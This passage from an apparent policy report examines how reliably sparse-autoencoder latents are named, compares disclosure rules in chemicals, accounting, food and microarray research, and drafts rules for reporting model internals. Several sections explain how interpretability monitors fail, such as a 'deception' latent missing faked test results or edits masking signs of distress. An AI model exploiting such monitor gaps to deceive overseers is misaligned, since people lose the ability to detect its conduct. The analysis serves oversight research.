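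Chen proposes two controls. The judge should beat the best rule that ignores the description, and its score should fall to that rule's level or below when the researcher swaps in another latent's description. One commercial judge passed both on passages cut at random points. In simulation, its correlation averaged 0.331 over 49 latents with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position scored 0.015. The descriptions therefore carry information about the latents, but they are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variance in activations.

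### Names from models that have learned nothing

Even a fair score does not show that the model learned the concept in the name. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and put them through the same naming and scoring procedure.

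The fuzzing scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual numbers with fresh random noise before feeding them to the trained model, so the same word had a different input each time. The resulting scores were close to chance. A random network apparently needs only consistent inputs to produce latents that a language model can describe.

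The explainer correctly described one latent from an untrained model as responding to the word "papers". A latent from another untrained model responded to "Stark" in its strongest examples, which mentioned Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer described this latent as responding to nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only that description would think the model had a concept of authority.

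Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They measured this by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. Only trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and were also well described.

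A good score for a name that covers many different words is therefore much better evidence of learning than a good score for a single word. Heap and colleagues claim only that average naming scores cannot show that SAEs have found something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

### Random parts inside the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder weights, which determine when each latent fires. In a third, they let the decoder directions move during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

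With the third baseline, the average naming score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines. This small gap is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it, which leaves plenty of room for learning. More importantly, the naming test depends only on when a latent fires, and the encoder could learn freely in both decoder baselines.

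The fixed encoder is therefore the fairest control for names, and it did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the size used here, that would still be about 22,000 plausible names. A developer that searches a whole dictionary for latents with convincing names should expect to find some even if training had little effect on when they fire.

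Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and suggest a new design should have to beat the random baselines by a wide margin.

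### When a latent misses cases that its name covers

A name such as "harmful requests" suggests that the latent fires on harmful requests in general. The strongest examples can't confirm this, because they include only passages on which it did fire.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested latents against an easily checked property, a word's first letter. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

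Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time to find which one the model used to identify "short" as starting with S. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. Latent 1085, a more specific latent, had taken over part of the function of the general "starts with S" latent, which they call absorption.

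The training loss encourages this for the same reason that it favours one "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square". If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, two latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the sum of those directions, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only 1.41.

A "deception" latent could fail in the same way on faked test results if the dictionary had a separate latent for those. A developer that monitored only the "deception" latent would then miss faked test results, even though every example it had checked fitted the name.

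Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where a single latent has clearly taken over and the general latent is completely inactive. It also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

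Tian and colleagues measured missed cases without relying on a name. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activated the latent its sensitivity.

Of the latents tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, 1,347 had a naming score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new passages, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Chance may explain some of the 82, because a latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23.

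The new passages could also have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blind check with human readers. The readers judged passages "indistinguishable" from a latent's real examples 79% of the time when the passages had failed to activate the latent, and 83% of the time when they had activated it. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

Only about 6% of the latents tested were well named but had poor sensitivity. The researchers had to leave out latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, so this figure does not cover rare subjects. Average sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. A developer that chooses a larger dictionary to capture more features may therefore get latents that fail to fire on more of the text their names describe.

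### The latents that carry the most activation

Researchers usually report the average naming score of a random sample of latents, which gives a latent that hardly ever fires the same weight as one that is nearly always active. Zhang and Wang argue that this is the wrong average for a dictionary people will use to explain a model. They derive five criteria for such a dictionary:

- no two latents represent the same concept;
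- the latents together cover all the concepts that matter;
- each latent represents only one concept;
- no latent is permanently inactive;
- only a few latents are active on any one input.

None of the five requires a second training run to find the same latents, so a dictionary could meet them all without being unique.

To see which latents matter most, Zhang and Wang calculate each one's share of the total activation on an input, which they call its dominance:

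$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6, its share of the total activation. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%. The dictionaries had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, so if all latents contributed equally, any ten would account for at most 0.25%.

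A ranking task tested the names. The judge reads a description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks the passages by activation. Guessing would give the correct order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, judges ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

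The gap is small on average and depends on the type of SAE. In BatchTopK dictionaries, accuracy rose from 61.5% for the most dominant quarter of latents to 69.9% for the least dominant quarter. JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only their share of the SAE's activation, so a dominant latent could still have little effect on what the model writes.

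A developer can test the names of the ten most active latents individually with very little effort. An error in one of those names would affect the explanation of far more inputs than an error in a typical latent's name.

### What an intervention adds

The naming tests examine what activates a latent, whereas an intervention shows how the latent affects the model's output, and the results can differ. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the latents fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together, so an explainer would give them different names.

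The two latents fired in different contexts, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, the model became more likely to produce "aim". The two directions' effects on the whole output were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for cases like this, where the dictionary splits one effect between latents that fire in different contexts. A developer would report two findings if it named these latents by their inputs, but might report only one if it named them by their effects.

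A successful intervention does not prove that a feature's name is right. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their baselines on an editing task that attempts to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from "Tokyo". The fully trained SAE scored 0.72, the SAE whose decoder directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.73, and the SAE with fixed decoder directions scored about 0.6.

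The mask can combine any latents that work, so a good score shows that the dictionary is useful for editing but reveals little about any one latent. Changing a single named latent tests its name more directly. Even then, the effect supports the name only if it is specific to that latent and consistent with the name, because shifting a model's activations in almost any direction changes the output.

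### The minimum evidence for a printed name

The amount of evidence a name needs depends on how readers will interpret it. The table applies the tests above to a latent that a developer wants to call "insecure code".

| What the reader may conclude | Evidence needed | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on insecure code | Judge's score on held-out passages from the whole range of activation, including near misses such as secure code | The same judge with another latent's description, and the best rule that ignores the description |
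| It fires on most insecure code | Share of new examples that activate it, for each common type of security flaw | A simple classifier trained on the model's activations and tested on the same examples |
| The model learned this concept in training | A good score on examples with many different words | The same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights |
| The latent affects the code the model writes | Results of strengthening and suppressing it | Random directions of the same size, and latents with similar decoder directions |

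The first row is the minimum for publishing the name. It is enough for a developer that uses the latent only to find transcripts worth reading, but one that relies on the latent to monitor the model also needs the second row. If the latent fires on only one type of flaw, the developer can keep the finding and publish a narrower name.

Testing more examples also gives a more precise estimate of how often the latent activates. If 9 out of 10 new examples activate it, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. With 45 out of 50, the range is about 79% to 96%. A language model can write 50 examples in minutes, though a person should check some of them. The comparison with random weights takes more compute because it requires training a second dictionary, but the developer has to do that only once to test all the names from the original dictionary.

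## How other disclosure rules name things with disputed boundaries

Regulators in other fields have long had to name things without clear boundaries. A plant extract has no fixed composition, companies divide up their accounts differently, and the measured amount of fibre in a food depends on the laboratory method. Rules on chemicals, financial reports, food labels and gene experiments all provide ways to report such things, each with known weaknesses. Only the rule on gene experiments appears in the interpretability literature, where Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent. The comparisons between AI and the other three are this report's own, not the regulators'.

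### Chemicals named by source and process

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, generally requires companies that make or import a substance to register it. Companies with the same substance have to register together and share data, so they need to agree on what counts as the same.

The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023) names most substances by their composition. A substance is named after one constituent if that constituent makes up at least 80% of it. If several constituents each make up between 10% and 80%, the substance is named as a "reaction mass" of them all. One product in the guidance contains 74% to 86% zolimidine and 4% to 12% imidazole, so its ranges span both thresholds. The agency recommends using the typical concentrations. If these are 77% zolimidine and 11% imidazole, the product is a reaction mass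 of the two, and if they are 85% and 5%, it is zolimidine.

This doesn't work for lavender oil or tar, which have too many constituents or vary too much. REACH calls these UVCBs, short for substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials. Their names give the source first and then the process. "Lavender, Lavandula hybrida, ext., acetylated" is an extract of one species of lavender, chemically modified by acetylation. The registrant must also name every constituent that makes up 10% or more of the substance, list the smaller ones it knows about, and describe its analytical methods well enough for others to reproduce them.

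A significant change of source or process usually creates a new substance. Diglycerides (a type of fat) from sunflower oil, soya oil and tallow are three different substances. ECHA treats an extract from another species as different "even if the chemical composition might be similar". The name records where the substance came from, so different names do not imply different contents.

The European Chemicals Agency identifies enzymes by their function. An international system numbers each type of enzyme according to the reaction it speeds up. Two enzyme concentrates with the same number can count as one substance even if they come from different organisms, as long as their hazards do not differ significantly.

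The number of substances can also depend on how the company argues its case. ECHA's example is a fragrance that a company makes in three grades from the same closely related molecules.

| Grade | Gamma-methyl ionone | Alpha-n-methyl ionone | Name under the usual thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80–85% | 3–11% | Gamma-methyl ionone |
| B | 65–75% | 10–20% | Reaction mass of the two |
| C | 50–60% | 20–30% | Reaction mass of the two |

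The company could register each grade separately, and a strict reading of the thresholds would require at least two registrations. ECHA's worked example uses only one, because the grades have very similar properties and uses, carry the same hazard classification, and are all covered by the available test data. The boundary depends on the register's purpose, which is to manage hazards.

### How chemical names go wrong

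The European Commission's *Substance Identity in REACH* (2016), a study by outside consultants, examined 2,202 registration files for 223 complex substances. Complex substances made up more than 22% of all registered substances in January 2014. In files for the same substance, the consultants found constituents with identical names but different identification numbers. Some companies had reported chemical elements where others had reported minerals, which made the results impossible to compare. The consultants called it "questionable" how the companies had established that their substances were the same.

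In some files, a single constituent had a range wider than 50%, which suggested that the company had defined its source or process too broadly. Many companies had also submitted the lead company's measurements, or typical values for the group, instead of their own measurements.

The consultants concluded that no single test of sameness would work for all complex substances. Narrower tests did work, such as a boiling range for petroleum products or a set of processing conditions for plant extracts. Files were also more consistent where an industry association had agreed on what its members should report. The files date from 2014, and the consultants did not assess whether they complied with the law. Work on narrower guidance continues. Concawe, the oil refiners' association, published its *Guidance to Registrants on Methods for the Identification of Petroleum UVCB Substances* in March 2026,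 almost two decades after REACH came into force.

In a more extreme example from ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2023), a company had registered a UVCB called "Hydrocarbons, C7-C8, cyclics", meaning ring-shaped hydrocarbons with seven or eight carbon atoms. The company listed the substance as one of its own constituents, along with methylcyclohexane, a single compound with seven carbon atoms. The listed concentrations added up to 200.2%.

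The product's name covered a whole family of compounds, but a laboratory note in the file suggested that it might be a single compound, methylcyclohexane. The company had supplied a chromatogram, a chart in which each compound should appear as a peak, but had left out the list of peaks and settings such as the temperature, so ECHA could not tell whether the main signal was one compound or several close together. It ordered the company to correct the reported composition and the name, and to describe the method fully.

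Regulators can also be too vague, so an authority that wants companies to name things precisely has to define its own terms first. In December 2014, ECHA ordered several registrants to provide better information about the identity of their substances. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, ECHA's Board of Appeal found in 2016 that the orders "breached the principle of legal certainty" because of some of the terms in them.

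### Accounting tags linked to a standard list

Listed companies in the EU publish their annual financial reports in a format called ESEF, which attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. The tags come from a standard list, or taxonomy, based on international accounting standards. Those standards leave companies some freedom in how they present their accounts, so a company may report an item that has no suitable tag, in which case it must create one.

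Analysts can't do much with a tag that only one company uses, so the rules require the company to link, or "anchor", the new tag to the standard tag with "the closest wider accounting meaning and/or scope". XBRL International, the organisation behind the tagging language, gives an example in draft guidance: an airline reports "Flight equipment (excluding aircraft)", which has no standard tag. The correct anchor is "Property, plant and equipment". "Non-current assets" would also include flight equipment but is much too broad, and "Other property, plant and equipment" doesn't fit because its definition excludes anything that the company reports separately.

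If a company's tag combines several standard tags, the company must also link it to those narrower tags. For example, "Share capital and share premium" is anchored to the broader tag "Equity attributable to owners of parent" and to the narrower tags "Issued capital" and "Share premium". A reader unfamiliar with the company's tag can then see which items it combines and where they belong.

Choosing the closest tag takes judgement. In a separate set of examples, XBRL International rejects "Financial assets" as an anchor for one item because "Financial assets at fair value" is closer. Both links would be true, but the first is less specific. XBRL International also admits in its guidance that finding the right anchor may require knowing why the company disclosed the item, and outside readers often don't know this.

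Even a correct anchor does not make two companies' figures comparable. If a second airline created a "flight equipment" tag that included aircraft, unlike the first airline's, it would have the same anchor. Linked tags may even measure different kinds of quantity. In one of XBRL International's examples, a tag for the number of cancelled shares (125,435,000) is linked to a standard tag for their value in money.

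The requirement also has gaps, because companies need not anchor subtotals of other items in the same statement or the detailed tags they add voluntarily to the notes. This matters little for a subtotal, because the file records which items add up to it. In one example, a software company reports £4,101 million from licences and £12,323 million from support, and its own tag for the sum, £16,424 million, needs no anchor. XBRL International's *Anchoring entity-specific disclosures* (2025), another draft, considers how regulators could make more use of anchors.

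### Fibre defined by the laboratory method

Dietary fibre is a mixture of many substances. EU food law defines it mainly as carbohydrate chains of three or more units that people neither digest nor absorb in the small intestine. Laboratories imitate digestion with enzymes and measure what is left, so the figure on the label depends on the method they use.

Older standard methods for measuring dietary fibre add alcohol to the digested sample and weigh the solids that settle out. Many short carbohydrate chains stay dissolved, so these methods miss them, but newer methods measure them too. A cereal bar with added short-chain fibre can therefore have two correct fibre values, and a manufacturer free to choose would have a reason to prefer the higher one.

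For years the UK recommended 18 grams of fibre a day, measured by a method that counts only certain carbohydrates as fibre and leaves out starch that resists digestion. In *Carbohydrates and Health* (2015), the government's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition switched to the broader methods used for food labels and raised the recommendation to 30 grams. The old 18 grams would have been about 23 or 24 by those methods, so about half of the 12-gram increase came from the change of method.

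Defining a quantity by the method used to measure it makes results repeatable without settling which substances should be called fibre. But people often report the number without the method. A nutrition label gives grams of fibre without saying how the laboratory measured them, just as a public summary can give a number of latents without the dictionary size.

### MIAME and the record of an experiment

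Biologists use microarrays, small slides carrying thousands of spots of DNA, to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Around 2000, results from different laboratories were hard to compare because the measurements had no common unit and depended on the design of the slide, the treatment of the sample and how researchers adjusted the raw numbers.

Brazma and colleagues proposed MIAME, the "minimum information about a microarray experiment", in 2001. It covers the design of the experiment, the design of the array, the samples, the procedure for applying them to the array, the measurements, and the adjustments that make measurements comparable. It does not prescribe a type of array or a statistical test, so two teams could both comply while disagreeing about whether a gene is more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue. The aim was to give other researchers enough information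 to work through such disagreements.

Many journals adopted the convention, but formal compliance did not guarantee that the information was available. In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues tried to reproduce analyses from 18 microarray articles in *Nature Genetics*. They reproduced two, reproduced six others partly or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce the remaining ten, mainly because the data were unavailable.

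Lan and colleagues cite three precedents for the effectiveness of standard guidelines: MIAME, the GRADE system for rating medical evidence, and a set of programming rules for software in cars and aircraft. MIAME is a good model for what to record, but the 2009 result makes it a weaker precedent for effectiveness than they suggest. Their proposals partly allow for this weakness. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say that people should test and refine an audit system in practice before relying on it.

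### Where the comparisons break down

If ECHA doubts a company's account of a solvent, a second laboratory can analyse a sample. Anyone can buy a cereal bar and measure its fibre. A closed AI model usually cannot be sent out in this way, because a copy of the weights would give the recipient the whole product rather than a sample of it. Outsiders can independently analyse open models such as Gemma, but they depend on the developer for access to most frontier models.

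Regulators can still find some errors from the documents alone. ECHA did not need a sample to see that a total of 200.2% was impossible. But a report on latents has few totals that must add up, so a false report is less likely to be detected this way. Microarray researchers could also deposit their raw measurements for others to reanalyse. A developer could likewise deposit recorded activations, and outsiders could train new dictionaries on them, but without the model they could not test the effect of strengthening or suppressing a latent.

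Naming by source and process assumes, as the European Commission's consultants state, that the same sources and manufacturing technology should give a similar composition. This assumption often fails for sparse autoencoders. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, two large dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Adding the seed to the name would fix this, but the name would then identify something closer to a single batch than a type of substance.

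The chemical and accounting rules also build on definitions that their fields already accept. Chemists agree on what a molecule of linalool is, even if they disagree about whether two lavender extracts are the same substance. An airline can link its flight equipment to property, plant and equipment because accountants have already defined that category. Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of concepts to which a developer could link its "strategic manipulation" latent, and someone would have to write one before a rule could require the link.

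## Ways to write a requirement without fixing the unit

Even without an agreed list of concepts, a legislator could require developers to report internal findings in a form that others can check. The legislator could name the unit in the rule, refer to a technical standard, let developers choose the unit but require them to record their choice, require a tested claim about the model's behaviour, or limit reports to units that recur in repeated runs.

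Researchers have argued for the ideas behind three of these approaches (revisable standards, tested claims and recurring units) as good practice for research and auditing, but not as law. The other two approaches and all the draft rule text below were created for this report as a basis for comparison.

Suppose the law treated addition as a dangerous ability and Meta had to report how Llama 3.1 8B does it. Addition is a convenient test case because researchers have already traced it both to 28 neurons in one layer and to latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski took three dictionaries for that layer and selected the latents that write into the same small part of activation space. They found 48 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, 87 in one of 131,072, and 50 in one of 262,144.

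### Naming the unit in law

> A developer must report every MLP neuron it has found to contribute to a listed capability, giving the layer, the neuron's number and the sign of its activation.

Meta would list 28 neurons. Looking them up doesn't require training a dictionary, so retraining or enlarging one would not change the report.

A requirement to disclose neurons works poorly when the best available finding is not about neurons. Transcoders, for example, have latents for word pairs such as "social security" that correspond to no single neuron. A developer would have to omit these latents or translate them into long lists of neurons that mean little individually. Sharkey and colleagues describe studying a network in three steps: divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. If a test fails, researchers revise either the description or the division, but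 a statute that specified neurons as the unit would rule out revising the division.

Model designs also change. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B, a mixture of experts, has 131,584 neurons, most of them unused on any one token. A law drafted with conventional models in mind would not settle whether a rarely used neuron counts.

Naming the latent instead would be worse. The first time a developer retrained its dictionary, most of the reported units could disappear.

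### Referring to a standard

> A developer must identify and count internal units according to the edition of the standard in force on the date of the report, and must state which edition it used.

The standard could prescribe a type of dictionary, its size, the training text and the number of random seeds. Developers' feature counts would then be comparable, as dietary fibre values are when laboratories use the same method. If researchers abandoned sparse autoencoders, the standards body could replace the method without a new law.

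Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be living documents on a public platform, where researchers can propose a rule, attach experiments for and against it, and revise it at any time. They argue that new official editions appear too slowly for a fast-moving field. They also want the evidence to be public so that nobody has to trust an authority with opaque reasons. But a legal duty needs a fixed text on a given date, so a regulator would have to adopt dated snapshots of the guidelines.

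A new edition could also raise a developer's count from 50 to 87 with no change in the model. Requiring developers to report once under both editions would show how much of any change in the count came from the method.

The bigger risk is that the standard arrives late. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI rules depend on technical standards that are still incomplete. Interpretability would be harder to standardise than most subjects because its researchers still disagree about what they are counting.

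### Leaving the choice to the developer

> A developer may describe an internal finding in any unit, but must record the model version, layer, method, settings, data and random seed, and must keep the files another party needs to find the unit again.

EU chemicals law similarly names a lavender extract by its source and process. Auditors would recognise the list, since in a worked example by Lan and colleagues they first fix the exact model checkpoint, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation data so that they can interpret any difference they find later.

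If Meta reported 87 latents and later trained a new dictionary, the report would still be true because the old dictionary would still be on file, but the report would not cover the new one.

Provenance does little to prevent selective reporting. A developer with 131,072 latents could publish flawless provenance records for only the twelve most reassuring. The rule could therefore also require the developer to report which concepts it looked for, how many latents it examined, and which searches failed. An auditor could then draw a random sample from the dictionary and compare it with the published examples. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend that research papers use random or full slices of data and report negative cases.

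Disclosures under this rule are hard to compare, since one developer may report 28 neurons and another 87 latents for the same mechanism. Having every developer also run its method on one shared open model would partly address this. If two methods gave 28 and 87 units for addition in Llama, readers would at least know not to treat a similar gap between two closed models as evidence that the models differ.

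Developers may object that the record exposes trade secrets, particularly the training text and the dictionary. They could give the full record to the regulator in confidence and publish only a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An auditor who later received the dictionary could confirm that it was the one used for the published claim. The hash would not show whether the labels were good.

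### Requiring a claim and a test of it

> A developer that relies on a finding about a model's internals in a statement about safety must say what the finding predicts about the model's behaviour, test that prediction by changing the relevant parts of the model, and report the result alongside the result of making the same change to control parts.

Under this rule the unit serves only as evidence, and either neurons or latents will do. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cuts Llama's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, close to the 30.6% left after removing the 87 latents' contributions.

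In the second result, 63 of the 87 latents closely match one of the neurons, and removing only those lowers accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 by themselves has no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Yet removing all 87 lowers accuracy far more than removing the 63, so the 24 seem to matter in combination. A developer that omitted them from its report would have understated the latents' combined effect.

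*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes the published argument closest to this rule. It says researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and rates work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests that action. The paper's checklist includes beating ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, holding up across seeds and settings, and leaving the model's other abilities intact.

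An experiment on distress in Gemma 3 27B comes fairly close to meeting the draft rule. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the model impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong, which made its replies increasingly frustrated. They traced the effect to candidate neurons, and a language model picked out the 41 that looked related to emotion. Then they multiplied the output weights of each of these neurons by −4. The share of conversations that a language model rated at least 5 out of 10 for frustration fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

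At least one of the 41 names looks doubtful. The strongest examples for a neuron labelled "emotional markers" include the time of an event in Cleveland and the date stamp on a web page. Under a rule based on names, that label would be a false entry. Here the claim is about what happens when someone changes all 41 neurons, so it does not depend on their names. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no control comparison with 41 random neurons. They also warn that careless use of such edits could remove a visible sign of trouble in a model. For example, a developer could lower a distress score this way without changing whatever caused the distress.

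Lan and colleagues argue that somebody has to define what counts as a successful intervention, because a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter in use. The rules should therefore require the developer to set the measure of behaviour before running the test.

### Reporting only what recurs

> A developer may report a unit, or the subspace that a group of units spans, only if it reappears in at least four of five runs with different random seeds.

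Song and colleagues call for consistency between runs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend closer study of the latents that reproduce across seeds and match what the layer computes. Making this advice a condition for disclosure goes a step further and has side effects.

The attraction is clearest for subspaces. The addition neurons write into a subspace of 16 dimensions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski selected their latents by how much of each decoder direction *d* lies inside it:

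$$\omega(d)=\frac{\|R^{\top}d\|}{\|d\|}$$

The columns of *R* are 16 perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The measure is 1 for a direction entirely inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. The cut-off was 0.4, while a random direction in this layer's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.06. Meta could report the subspace once, whether a dictionary covered it with 48 latents or 87. The matches in the three dictionaries are not independent rediscoveries, though, because the researchers already had the subspace and searched for latents that fit it.

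Applied to single latents, the rule would exclude most of a dictionary's activity. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, latents that recurred in a second run accounted for 29.6% of activity in a dictionary of 32,000 latents and only 13.7% in one of a million. The rule would also give a developer with a worrying latent an incentive to train more dictionaries until the latent failed to meet the threshold and could lawfully be omitted. It would be safer to require developers to report every latent they acted on, with its recurrence rate.

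Training five transcoders per layer would also be a serious expense for a frontier model. A transcoder with 262,144 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights (2 × 2,560 × 262,144), roughly a third as many as the model itself. Five runs for each of the 34 layers would produce about 228 billion weights in total. Each of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK runs processed about 490 million tokens.

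A regulator could limit the computation needed by requiring repeat runs only for the layers that contain the reported units. The developer could also record the activations once and reuse them for every seed, or estimate stability from one dictionary, as Lim and colleagues did on small models.

### Four changes to the same report

The table follows a report under each rule when the developer changes its dictionary, its method or its model.

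| Rule | Dictionary retrained | Dictionary enlarged | Another method | Model updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron named in law | No effect | No effect | Findings need translating into neurons | Numbers survive fine-tuning but not a new model |
| Revisable standard | Units may change; counts stay comparable | Needs a new edition | Needs a new edition | Repeat the prescribed procedure |
| Free choice with provenance | Old report stays true; new units may differ | Old report stays true; count may change | Old report stays true; no common unit | Old report covers the old version only |
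| Claim with intervention | Repeat the test with the new units | Repeat the test with the new units | Repeat the test with the new units | Repeat the test on the new version |
| Recurring units only | Most reported units should return | Some units drop out and others qualify | Subspaces can be compared, latents mostly not | Train several dictionaries again |

Model updates cause problems under every rule. A neuron may keep its number but do something different after an update, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during later training.

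A claim backed by an intervention is probably the easiest to renew after a small update, because the developer can start by repeating the test with the old units. If suppressing them still has the reported effect, the claim holds for the new version. If not, the developer has to look for the units again. The rule also works well with a provenance requirement, since an auditor can't repeat an intervention without knowing exactly which parts the developer changed.

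### A record for one real pair

The usefulness of a provenance rule depends on the records people file under it. Shabalin and Piotrowski illustrate their work with one neuron, N1938, and one transcoder latent, F10995, that behave almost alike. The table lists what a complete record of the pair would contain. "Empty" means they give no value when presenting the pair, and "implied" means the value comes from their description of a larger set of pairs.

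| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B, base version (implied) |
| Layer | 20 |
| Method | JumpReLU transcoder from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 3 (implied) |
| Dictionary size | About 262,000 latents (implied) |
| Random seed and training data | Empty |
| Neuron | N1938; sign of activation empty |
| Latent | F10995 |
| Matching rule | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron |
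| The pair's own cosines | Empty |
| Recurrence in another seed | Empty |
| Correlation with the neuron | AUC 0.9997; Spearman correlation 0.86 |
| How typical the pair is | 87.8th percentile by AUC |
| Text behind the correlation | Empty |
| Name | Empty |
| Evidence for the name | Empty |
| Effect of an intervention | Empty |

These gaps would matter in a disclosure, though they are not a fault in a research paper, where the pair only has to illustrate a correlation. The seed experiments used other transcoders, at layer 22, so they do not show whether F10995 would reappear with a different seed. Without the sign, a reader cannot tell which of the neuron's two signed units the latent matches.

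An auditor could still find the pair, since Google has published the model and the dictionaries. But the model has several dictionaries, and entry 10995 in the wrong one would be an unrelated latent.

The AUC is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent fires than on a random token where it does not. A value of 0.9997 is nearly perfect, but it does not mean that the two fire on the same text. If the latent fired on 100 of a million tokens, the neuron would still be more active on about 300 of the other tokens than on a typical one of those 100. The Spearman correlation compares the ranking of tokens by the latent's strength with their ranking by the neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate it only on tokens where the latent is active.

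The percentile is the most useful entry in the record, but developers rarely supply one. Here, readers can see from it that this example is better than average and that about one in eight pairs does better. In the larger set of pairs, which covers seven layers, 29% had an AUC below 0.7.

Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the pairs in that set for their similar decoder directions and let the encoders vary. The median AUC was about 0.998 for pairs with an encoder cosine of at least 0.85, but about 0.61, not much better than guessing, for pairs below 0.5. A developer that matched units by decoder direction alone could therefore report two units as the same even though they fire on different text.

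A list of 10,000 such records would look thorough but could easily mislead readers. If 95% of the names were right, 500 would be wrong, and readers could not tell which. To limit false assurance, a regulator could ask for a short report on the findings that affected a decision, a statement of how much of the model's activity those findings leave unexplained, and the full list only as an annex for auditors.

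### When a developer finds nothing

A developer may also report that it searched a model for some dangerous knowledge and found no feature for it. An incomplete dictionary cannot support that claim by itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a rough idea of how much a dictionary misses. They checked their transcoders for the neurons in the layer, which certainly exist, and counted a neuron as found if at least one latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the neuron's output direction.

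| Dictionary size | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78.3% |
| 65,000 | 86.7% |
| 128,000 | 89.9% |
| 256,000 | 93.3% |
| 1 million | 93.0% |

The layer has 10,240 neurons, so the smallest dictionary missed about 2,200 and the largest still missed about 700. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen 3.5 35B, an ordinary transcoder found only 25.6% of the neurons in one layer, and was more likely to find those that fire often. A dictionary would therefore tend to miss a representation of a rare and dangerous subject.

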